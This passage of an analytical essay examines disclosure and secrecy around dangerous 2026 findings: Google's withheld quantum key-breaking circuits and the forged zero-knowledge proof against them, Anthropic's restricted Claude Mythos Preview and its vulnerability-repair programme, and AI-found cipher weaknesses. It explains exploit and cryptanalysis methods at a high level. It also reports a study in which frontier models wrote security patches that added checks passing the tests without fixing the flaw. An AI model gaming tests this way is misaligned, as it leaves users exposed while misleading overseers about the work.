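These results are all hard to apply to o1. The modeled race has one finish and one winner, but DeepSeek arrived second and won a large audience, and OpenAI stayed in business. Companies also choose what to announce, so rivals may learn about a company's best results but not its failures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing itself will make developers more secretive, which would leave the public less able to debate the risks.

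Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) provide a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a game in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, but they found no difference.

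The researchers then found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and that players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. This fits the worry that announcing a lead makes rivals less careful, but the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a disaster in the racing models harms everyone.

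## Google's withheld quantum circuits and their proof, March to June 2026

On 31 March 2026, Google announced a result in quantum computing but withheld the method behind it. The case matters for AI companies because Google also tried to let anyone check the claim. The NSA offered no way to check its attack on SHA in 1994, and in 2008 Kaminsky could only ask people to trust him and the few experts he had told.

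### The cost of breaking a 256-bit key

Google's target was the elliptic-curve cryptography that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. A user picks a secret number *k* and publishes the point they reach by adding a fixed starting point to itself *k* times. With 256-bit numbers, no ordinary computer can work back from the published point to *k* in a practical time. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could, but no existing one is large enough.

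Researchers usually describe the resources such an attack needs by counting logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the machine's working memory, and each consists of hundreds of unreliable physical qubits that together correct errors. Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1, are slow to carry out reliably, so their number largely determines how long the attack takes.

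Babbush and colleagues claimed two versions of the attack, one using at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. An earlier estimate by Daniel Litinski needed about 200 million gates and more than 2,200 logical qubits. Another, by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, needed only 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates. Google's versions therefore came close to the lowest earlier qubit count and used less than half the lowest earlier gate count.

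Nearly all the work is adding points. Shor's algorithm handles two 256-bit numbers, which would take 512 additions if done one bit at a time. Google's version handles 16 bits at a time and looks up the point to add in a table of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 entries, which reduces the number of additions to 32. A lookup can replace the first addition, and extra work on an ordinary computer can replace the last three, which leaves 28. Each addition needs three lookups, which together use 3 × 65,536 = 196,608 Toffoli gates.

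| | Low-qubit version | Low-gate version |
|---|---|---|
| Toffoli gates for one addition | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 |
| With the table lookups | 2,896,608 | 2,296,608 |
| For 28 additions | 81.1 million | 64.3 million |
| Qubits for one addition | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| With 16 more to select the table entry | 1,191 | 1,441 |

Google rounded these totals up for its headline figures. It assumed each Toffoli gate would take about 15 microseconds on a machine built from superconducting qubits, so 70 million would take about 18 minutes. An attacker could do half the work in advance and finish about nine minutes after seeing the victim's key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might be able to redirect one before it is recorded. The machine would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

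### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google's researchers had published their earlier methods for breaking RSA in full. Craig Gidney, who found the more efficient way to add points in 2025, expected to publish that too, but recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that he met objections. He put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at more than 10 percent but not more than 50. If one did arrive that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and publishing the method might help attackers more than defenders. As a compromise, the team withheld the method and published the computing resources it requires, with a proof.

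Babbush and colleagues defended this as a form of coordinated disclosure, in which people who find a flaw often wait longer to disclose it when it is hard to fix, as it is with a cryptocurrency's signatures. The team also had reason to support its figures with evidence, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence and an alarming, unsupported claim could do damage even if it were false.

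In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) say that Google consulted the US government before publishing, and they urge other research teams to follow its example.

It is unclear whom the secrecy would have stopped. Using the circuits requires a quantum computer far larger than any that exists, and an organization able to build one could probably also hire people to design circuits for it. Secrecy might do more to stop someone who rented or stole time on another organization's machine.

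### Two ways to back a secret claim

A hash commitment is the simpler way to support a secret claim. Suppose a researcher discovers in March that 8,051 is 83 × 97 and wants credit without revealing the factors. She writes them in a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash, or fingerprint. In September she publishes the file itself. Anyone can hash it, see that the result matches the hash from March, and check the multiplication.

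The random number stops people from guessing the contents. Without it, they could hash every plausible pair of factors until one matched the fingerprint.

Until September, nobody can tell whether the researcher is right. If she had written 81 × 99 by mistake, the fingerprint would have looked just as valid. A commitment proves nothing until its owner reveals the file, and then it proves only that the file existed by a certain date. It also doesn't show how many other commitments the same person made, so someone could commit to ten predictions and later reveal only the one that came true.

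Commitments are still useful when the main question is who had what and when. In October 2026, Google's researchers used them in a public competition to design quantum circuits for other purposes, such as simulating fusion reactors. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, committed to their own best solutions and promised to release them when the competition ended, so that contestants could confirm the team had not copied from their entries. Anthropic also used commitments in 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview.

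A zero-knowledge proof lets people check the claim immediately. In the identification scheme that drew a secrecy order in 1987, only the terminal could verify the card's proof, because the terminal had chosen the random questions. Google needed a proof that anyone could check at any time without sending Google questions.

### How Google's proof works

Google first had to decide what to prove. An ordinary computer cannot check most quantum circuits with more than about 40 qubits. But Google had built its addition circuit only from operations that turn one definite string of bits into another, apart from a change of sign that is easy to track. An ordinary computer can quickly test such a circuit on any one input, even though a quantum computer would run it on a vast number of inputs at once.

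The proof shows that Google ran a public program on a secret circuit and that the program accepted it. The program works as follows:

1. It reads the secret circuit, a list of up to 17 million operations.
2. It calculates the circuit's SHA-256 fingerprint for publication, which commits Google to that circuit.
3. It uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs.
4. It simulates the circuit on each input, checks that the circuit adds the points correctly, and counts the qubits and Toffoli gates.
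5. If all the answers are right and the counts are within the stated limits, it outputs the fingerprint and the limits. Otherwise it stops with an error.

The program ran inside SP1, a simulated processor that produces a proof that it ran the program correctly. Each step follows from the previous one by fixed rules, so SP1 can express a run of billions of steps as equations and produce a short proof that some input satisfies them all. Anyone can check that proof without seeing the circuit.

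Google generated the test inputs from the circuit itself, and these take the place of the terminal's random questions. If the inputs had been fixed in advance, Google could have designed a circuit that worked only on those. But changing even one byte of the circuit produces a completely different set of tests. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, two of the three inventors of the identification scheme, devised this technique in the 1980s.

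A circuit that gave wrong answers for 1 percent of inputs would pass all the tests with probability

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰.

Someone trying to cheat could keep getting new tests by making trivial changes to the circuit, but would need about 2¹³⁰ attempts, far more than any computer could make. The proof therefore shows that the circuit gives the right answer for at least 99 percent of inputs. This is enough for Shor's algorithm, because errors on 1 percent of the inputs to its additions make the calculation fail at most about 1 percent of the time.

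The proof covers a single addition. The step to 28 additions uses methods published years earlier, so readers could check that step themselves. The figures of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof can't support because it is only about a circuit.

The proof also relies on elliptic curves, as Babbush and colleagues point out, so someone with the quantum computer they warn about could forge it.

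### The forged proof

On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that passed Google's own check, with better figures than both of Google's circuits on every measure. Forging it did not require a quantum computer.

| | Google, low-qubit | Google, low-gate | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 | 1,164 |
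| Toffoli gates | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 0 |

A circuit with no Toffoli gates cannot add points on a curve, because the addition involves multiplying numbers and the remaining gates can only flip, swap and XOR bits. Such a circuit is linear, like DES without its S-boxes. The forger, Keegan Ryan, had in fact used almost six million Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes the two errors in Google's program that let him hide these gates.

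The first concerned the number that gives each operation's type. The program used this number twice, once to decide whether to count the operation and once to carry it out, but never checked that it was valid. With a carefully chosen invalid number, Ryan made the program perform a Toffoli gate without counting it.

The second error let him use one qubit as both inputs and the output of the same gate. A Toffoli gate replaces *c* with *c* ⊕ (*a* AND *b*). If all three are the same qubit *q*, the result is *q* ⊕ *q*, which is always 0. A quantum computer's gates must be reversible, so they can't erase a value this way. Ryan could therefore skip the work of clearing temporary values reversibly, which takes much of the effort in designing real circuits.

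He still had to work to reduce the number of qubits. His first version needed 1,288, and he cut this to 1,164 with a space-saving method that John Proos and Christof Zalka published in 2003.

SP1 had correctly proved that Google's program accepted a hidden input, but the program should have rejected that input. Google corrected the program and published new proofs for the same circuits. Since the corrected program also accepted the original circuits, they had not depended on the program's errors.

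Ryan could have made the program report any number of Toffoli gates. If he had chosen 1.9 million instead of zero, nobody could have distinguished his proof from that of a real advance by checking it. For the first 17 days, a reader who verified Google's proof learned only that Google had either good circuits or a way to fool its own program. Google's reputation made good circuits far more likely, but the proof was supposed to convince readers without relying on that reputation.

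Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and the people who write the code. That can be an improvement if outsiders can examine the code. People who distrusted the panel that vouched for Skipjack in 1993 had nothing to examine. Ryan found these errors because Google had published its program with thorough instructions, but the corrected program may contain other errors. In August the AI company doubleAI said its agents had found gaps in the checks used by a public competition based on Google's paper, according to Quantum Zeitgeist.

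### Schrottenloher's open circuits

On 1 June, 62 days after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria submitted a paper with his own circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes the whole design and provides code that builds and tests it. His circuits need slightly more qubits than Google's but about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates.

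| One point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, low-qubit | 1,175 | at most 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, low-qubit | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, low-gate | 1,425 | at most 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, low-gate | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Google published only upper limits, so its circuits may be a little better than the table suggests. Gidney, who knows the real figures, confirmed that Schrottenloher had matched the circuits and slightly reduced the number of Toffoli gates.

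Adding two points requires one division and one multiplication of 256-bit numbers, and these two steps account for 90 percent of the Toffoli gates in Schrottenloher's low-qubit circuit. The main clue was a more efficient way to do such arithmetic, which Google's researchers had published in October 2025 in a paper on decoded quantum interferometry, a quantum algorithm for optimization problems. Schrottenloher adapted the method to elliptic curves.

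The method runs Euclid's algorithm, a procedure for finding common divisors, and records the outcome of each decision. It then replays the record backwards on a second number. In a small example, the method multiplies 5 by 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 7.

The first stage starts with the pair (7, 3). In each step, if the second number is odd, the stage subtracts the first number from it, swapping the two beforehand if the first is larger. Every step ends by halving the second number. The second stage starts with (5, 0) and works from step 4 back to step 1. In each step, it doubles the second number, adds the first number to it if the original step subtracted, and then swaps the two if the original step swapped. It keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 7.

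| Step | Recorded decisions | First stage, read downwards from (7, 3) | Second stage, read upwards from (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | swap, subtract, halve | (3, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | halve | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 3 | swap, subtract, halve | (1, 1) | (1, 5) |
| 4 | subtract, halve | (1, 0) | (5, 5) |

The second stage ends with 1, the remainder of 3 × 5 = 15. Running the second stage in reverse divides instead of multiplying.

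The first stage always ends with (1, 0), whatever number it started from, so the record holds all the information about the 3. The numbers shrink as the record grows, so the circuit can store the record in the qubits the numbers no longer occupy. Afterwards, running the first stage backwards turns the record into 3 again and leaves nothing to clean up. Earlier circuits calculated a separate inverse, multiplied by it, and then had to undo the calculation.

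For 256-bit numbers, Schrottenloher allows about 400 steps. The decisions in each group of three steps have 27 possible combinations, which fit in five bits, so recording all the decisions takes about 667 qubits. The second stage needs two more 256-bit numbers, which brings the total to 1,179 of the circuit's 1,192 qubits.

He saved many gates by exploiting the prime number that Bitcoin's curve uses, which is very close to 2²⁵⁶ and therefore makes remainders easy to calculate. For an arbitrary prime, the low-qubit circuit would need 3.6 million Toffoli gates instead of 2.4 million.

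Google's announcement helped Schrottenloher in other ways too. Babbush and colleagues had said they used the standard form of Shor's algorithm, added points with table lookups, and needed about 4.5 qubits for each bit of the key. From those details, he could rule out several other designs and knew what target was achievable. But he was also unusually well placed to find the answer, because he had co-authored the earlier estimate with the fewest qubits. He might have made the same connection without the announcement, though probably not so soon.

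His paper mentions no AI tools. The first open reproduction seems to have been the work of one specialist who had read the two relevant papers.

### What people with AI agents added

AI agents played a much larger part in improving the circuits. On 30 May the company Eigen Labs opened a public competition, ECDSA.Fail. It tested circuits using Google's method and ranked them by the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people took part with AI coding agents, many of which proposed changes, tested them and tried again for long periods with little supervision.

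Two of the organizers had already tried this approach. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that one of them had used a group of agents to get 80 percent of the way to Google's result. It is unclear what that percentage measured, since the competition's starting circuit still scored about three and a half times as high as Google's low-gate version (lower is better).

The agents did not find the record-and-replay method on their own. Entries using it appeared only after Schrottenloher's paper, although Google's earlier paper had been public for months. This is weak evidence about what the agents could do, because the competition was only days old and had few participants.

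The contestants progressed quickly once they had the method. By 26 July their best circuit used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates, half of Google's score. That comparison overstates their improvement, because their circuit received one of the two points as ordinary data instead of looking it up in a quantum table. A version that could use such a table needed 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, for a score about a third lower than Google's.

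The competition also showed that a flawed circuit could pass Google's tests. The best circuit passed all 9,024, but it failed on 0.192 percent of the 100,000 other inputs that Long and colleagues tried. At that rate, a circuit would fail about 17 of 9,024 tests on average and pass them all about once in 34 million attempts. The tests depended on the circuit's bytes, so contestants could change them by adding pairs of operations that cancelled out, and they searched this way for a set of tests the circuit would pass.

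This doesn't undermine Google's claim, which allowed for errors in up to 1 percent of inputs, but a perfect score is much weaker evidence of a perfect circuit than it appears. For their own competition in October, Khattar and colleagues mixed a secret number into the calculation that chose the tests, so contestants could not search for easy tests.

Other researchers continued to build on the open designs. In September, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) presented a circuit with about 45 percent fewer Toffoli gates and 49 fewer qubits than Google's low-gate limit, counting the table lookups for both.

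### Why Gidney expected the secret to be short-lived

On the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Gidney congratulated him and said that Google's team had not expected the secret to last the year.

The team's own publications were the main reason. Quantum circuits for very different purposes use the same adders, multipliers and table lookups, so a better multiplier for one usually improves the others. The paper on decoded quantum interferometry had already described the multiplication method when Google announced its results. "To keep one secret, you have to keep another," Gidney wrote. To protect the circuits for breaking keys, Google would have had to withhold a method that was also useful for harmless problems.

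IBM had also hidden its design rules for DES to keep an attack secret. Unlike IBM, Google had already published the most important part of what it was trying to hide.

Gidney thought the approach would fail even without such clues. Announcing a secret draws attention to it, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number of people working on one problem by a hundred. Just knowing that a solution exists can also help someone find it. Bostrom had described both hazards, and ECDSA.Fail is a good example of the first, since its organizers created it in response to Google's paper.

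His third reason was that criminals and hostile governments can learn from the proof exactly whom to threaten. That would matter little while nobody could run the circuits. But he thought that if code-breaking quantum computers existed, it would be idiotic to advertise that only one person or team knew how to greatly reduce the resources their attacks needed.

The secrecy gave defenders about two extra months, while Google's own plan for replacing its vulnerable cryptography ran until 2029. Since nobody had a machine that could use the circuits, the early disclosure probably did little harm, but the delay can't have done much good. Schrottenloher's paper also gave defenders better evidence than the proof, because they could inspect his circuits instead of relying on the program that checked Google's.

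Gidney concluded that Google's researchers "should just publish openly". But in August, doubleAI announced an AI-designed circuit with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates, and published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuit. doubleAI did not submit the circuit to ECDSA.Fail because entries there become public. By September, Long and colleagues had reported an open circuit whose score was only about 5 percent higher than doubleAI's.

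## Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access, April to September 2026

On 7 April 2026, a week after Google's announcement, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could already break into ordinary computers. Google's secret circuits, by contrast, were useless without a quantum computer that nobody had built. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It let chosen organizations use it to find and repair flaws in important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

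Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, as well as more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic added about 150 more organizations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

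Unlike OpenAI's delay with GPT-2, this one gave defenders something definite to do, because they could repair most of the flaws the model found.

### From a flaw to an exploit

To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, the code or data that turns the flaw into a working attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. When a computer asked to connect to FreeBSD's file-sharing service, the server copied part of the request into a 128-byte area of memory, starting 32 bytes in. That left room for 96 bytes, but the server accepted up to 400. An attacker could therefore overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory and change what the server did next.

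Mythos Preview found this flaw and wrote an exploit for it with no human help after the first instruction. The exploit rearranges pieces of FreeBSD's own code to add the attacker's key to the list of keys that give full control of the server. The attack took more than 1,000 bytes, but only 200 of the 304 bytes were usable, so the model split it into six requests.

Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw only with human guidance. In a test on the Firefox browser that left out some of its defences, Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. Carlini and colleagues say they did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

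Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all the other flaws the model had found. It claimed there were thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but more than 99 percent had not yet been fixed. Naming such broad targets created little attention hazard, since attackers already know that browsers are worth attacking, but it also gave outsiders almost nothing to check.

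Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this problem and published 15 hash commitments, which are fingerprints of the reports and exploits they were keeping secret. They promised to replace each fingerprint with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people who could fix it. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. On 17 July the post still showed all 15 fingerprints.

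Two of the flaws from the April post have probably become public on the disclosure dashboard that Anthropic (2026) opened in May. The dashboard includes similar flaws in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, and in Botan, a cryptography library. But it uses a different hash function on differently formatted documents, so its entries can't confirm the April fingerprints.

### What outside testers found

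The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The harder test simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview gained full control of the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

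The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, since a rise from three successes to six could easily be due to chance.

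These tests were more independent than the 1993 review of Skipjack, because AISI ran the model itself and published the success rates.

Academics also built harder tests of exploit writing, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. ExploitBench gives a model 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and automatically checks how much control each exploit gains. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 using 21 of the flaws. No other model gained full control under the same conditions, although one did so with two flaws when it ran in its developer's own software. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the academics verified the results.

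In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI combined about fifteen such benchmarks into a single score and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The later version of Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, but Epoch AI found that many of them had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

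It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. Among 21 organizations with access, the number of serious flaws published was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching. Anthropic's search of the OpenBSD operating system, for example, took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. With the same budget, an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

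Curl, a program for transferring data, is a useful comparison because its maintainers had already searched its code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one new flaw there, of low severity. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* nevertheless described the discovery of unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. The higher counts of flaws alone can't support that, because they could reflect a larger search rather than a better model.

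Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Attackers could already search for flaws with public models, so by restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic mainly kept them from using it to exploit the flaws they found.

### Many reports and few repairs

From May, outsiders could follow part of the repair work through Anthropic's dashboard, which covers open-source software. Anthropic's models find possible flaws, outside security companies check some of them, and each program's maintainers receive the reports. The dashboard includes a ledger of fingerprints, to which Anthropic adds details as it reports each flaw and the disclosure deadline passes.

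The table combines Anthropic's latest figures with earlier ones from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and from two articles by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

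| | Late May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | at least 2,298 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck used the last row and called the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that Anthropic's figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, while 217 covers only the ledger entries marked "fixed". The larger number is the better measure of repairs, but it is only 12 percent of the flaws reported and doesn't show how many users have installed the repairs.

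Between May and November, the models produced about 91 new candidate flaws a day, while maintainers released about three repairs a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to repair the 4,458 flaws they knew about but had not repaired. Some will never need a repair, because the report was wrong or the maintainers consider the flaw harmless.

The outside companies confirmed 94.2 percent of the candidates they examined. But they had examined only 17 percent of the total, and Anthropic had asked them to prioritize the most serious ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The rate also counts real flaws that someone had already reported.

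Checking candidate vulnerabilities took more people than Anthropic had. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that about 6,000 of more than 29,000 had been reviewed. Projects could now choose to receive reports that nobody outside Anthropic had checked. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers and warned that they could include false alarms. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 such reports, rated six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

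AI may eventually write the repairs too, but so far it does so badly. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to repair six complex flaws under various conditions. The models seldom blocked every way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved. They often repaired only some of the affected code, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the underlying flaw.

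VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates in the ledger had risen from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase shows that the models kept finding the same flaws. Garrity mistakenly saw it as confirming his prediction that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic held on to them.

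Garrity had better evidence of rediscovery in September, when he counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An attacker could presumably have found some of these too. Anthropic's unreported findings are also a risk, since anyone who stole them would have thousands of leads to investigate.

The dashboard leaves out the repairs that Glasswing partners make to their own products, and these may be the programme's largest benefit. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

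In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) defended restricted access by saying it had given defenders time before similar models became widely available. That is plausible for large companies with staff to repair their products and a way to send updates to customers. For much of that period, open-source maintainers, many with far fewer people, received reports faster than they could deal with them, so an earlier start helps them only if somebody also pays for more repairs.

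Mythos Preview also made it quicker and cheaper to turn a published patch into an attack. Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 known flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Two of the most sophisticated took less than a day each and cost under $2,000. Anyone with a similar model could do the same with the patches that Glasswing produces.

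### Competitors, governments and the general release

OpenAI matched one of Mythos Preview's results within about five weeks. The Decoder reported that in AISI's May tests, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for security work, also gained full control of the simulated company network in its best attempt. Five weeks is too little time to develop such a model from scratch, so OpenAI must have been close already. Anthropic's announcement probably gave it little technical help, since by Anthropic's account the ability came from general progress of the kind every leading laboratory was pursuing.

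In June, Mythos Preview still had a clear lead in exploit writing. Epoch AI's estimate implies that other models would match it around November 2026 if progress continued at the usual rate. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

On 9 June, only nine weeks after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not yet have access to all of its hacking ability. Anthropic kept the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for approved users.

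The evidence on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without such safeguards, mostly concerns finding flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and writing a reliable exploit is often harder still. AISLE's result therefore falls well short of showing that these models match Mythos Preview.

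The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning on 22 June. According to press accounts, the US government placed export-style restrictions on Anthropic's models that month. It is unclear from this description whether Anthropic faced a legal order or agreed to a request. A request alone can be enough to restrict access, as it was when Xerox held back Merkle's ciphers.

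In September, five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said its new model, Astra, had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to release the model widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

Anthropic had already received complaints about such interruptions. In the same week as OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic released updated models whose safeguards would interfere with some users' security work about 60 percent less often. Such interference is hard to avoid because defenders and attackers often make the same request, such as asking a model to find the flaws in a program. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who must qualify for each, so that it could judge the person asking as well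 as the request.

### The marketing charge

Garrity had begun tracking Glasswing because he wondered whether it was mainly overhyped marketing. Anthropic had made large claims with little evidence. VulnCheck reported that in April he searched the public records of software flaws and found only 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers. In June he counted ten flaws that Anthropic still had not disclosed after its own 90-day deadline.

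ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* called the programme Anthropic's "IPO story". Anthropic expanded it in June, at about the same time as it filed confidentially for a stock market listing and raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The critics have commercial interests too. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck's November article ends with an advertisement for its products.

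Anthropic responded to the doubts by offering ways to check its claims, first the fingerprints and then the dashboard. It also spent money on its warning, but this is an ambiguous signal, because a company that wanted customers for an expensive security product might have made a similar offer of free use. Free use costs a model's owner less than the list price, and partners who come to depend on Mythos Preview have to pay once the free period ends.

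The companies' behaviour in September fits less well with the charge that talk of danger is mainly a way to attract investors. If it were, the company closer to selling shares would have had more reason to emphasize danger. Yet Anthropic, which could have filed its public prospectus within days, was telling customers that its safeguards would get in their way less often, while OpenAI, at an earlier stage of its own listing, sounded more worried. But Anthropic may have decided that by then investors cared more about satisfied customers.

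A joint warning in August was easier to dismiss. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies said in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks with AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. The letter was cheap talk in the economists' sense, but it followed real attacks on water systems and other infrastructure.

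The outside tests support Anthropic's claim about exploits, whatever its motives were. Its claims about severity have held up less well. In April Anthropic reported that its contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89 percent of 198 flaws. By September Garrity had compared Claude's ratings with those of the maintainers, and found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 percent that way.

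Maintainers usually know better which parts of their program an attacker can reach, though they may also be reluctant to call their own flaws critical. If the same gap applied to everything Claude found, maintainers would agree with it on only about 56 of every 100 flaws it called serious.

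## AI discoveries about deployed cryptography, July to December 2026

Most of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in the spring were programmers' mistakes, which a patch can correct. By July it was also finding weaknesses in the mathematics of ciphers. Such a weakness affects every program that uses the cipher, however carefully it is written. Anthropic published two of the resulting attacks in full that month. In November it published results on lattice cryptography after outside cryptographers reviewed them. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but did not name the algorithm.

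### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

HAWK was a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. It had reached the third round of a NIST competition, and experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview developed in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised it on organizing the work.

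HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The public key describes the grid in a way that hides its simple shape, and a forger has to recover a simple description. A symmetry of the grid is a way to move all its points that leaves the grid looking the same, as a quarter turn does for a square grid. Mythos Preview found a symmetry that nobody had exploited. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker but didn't know whether anyone could find one.

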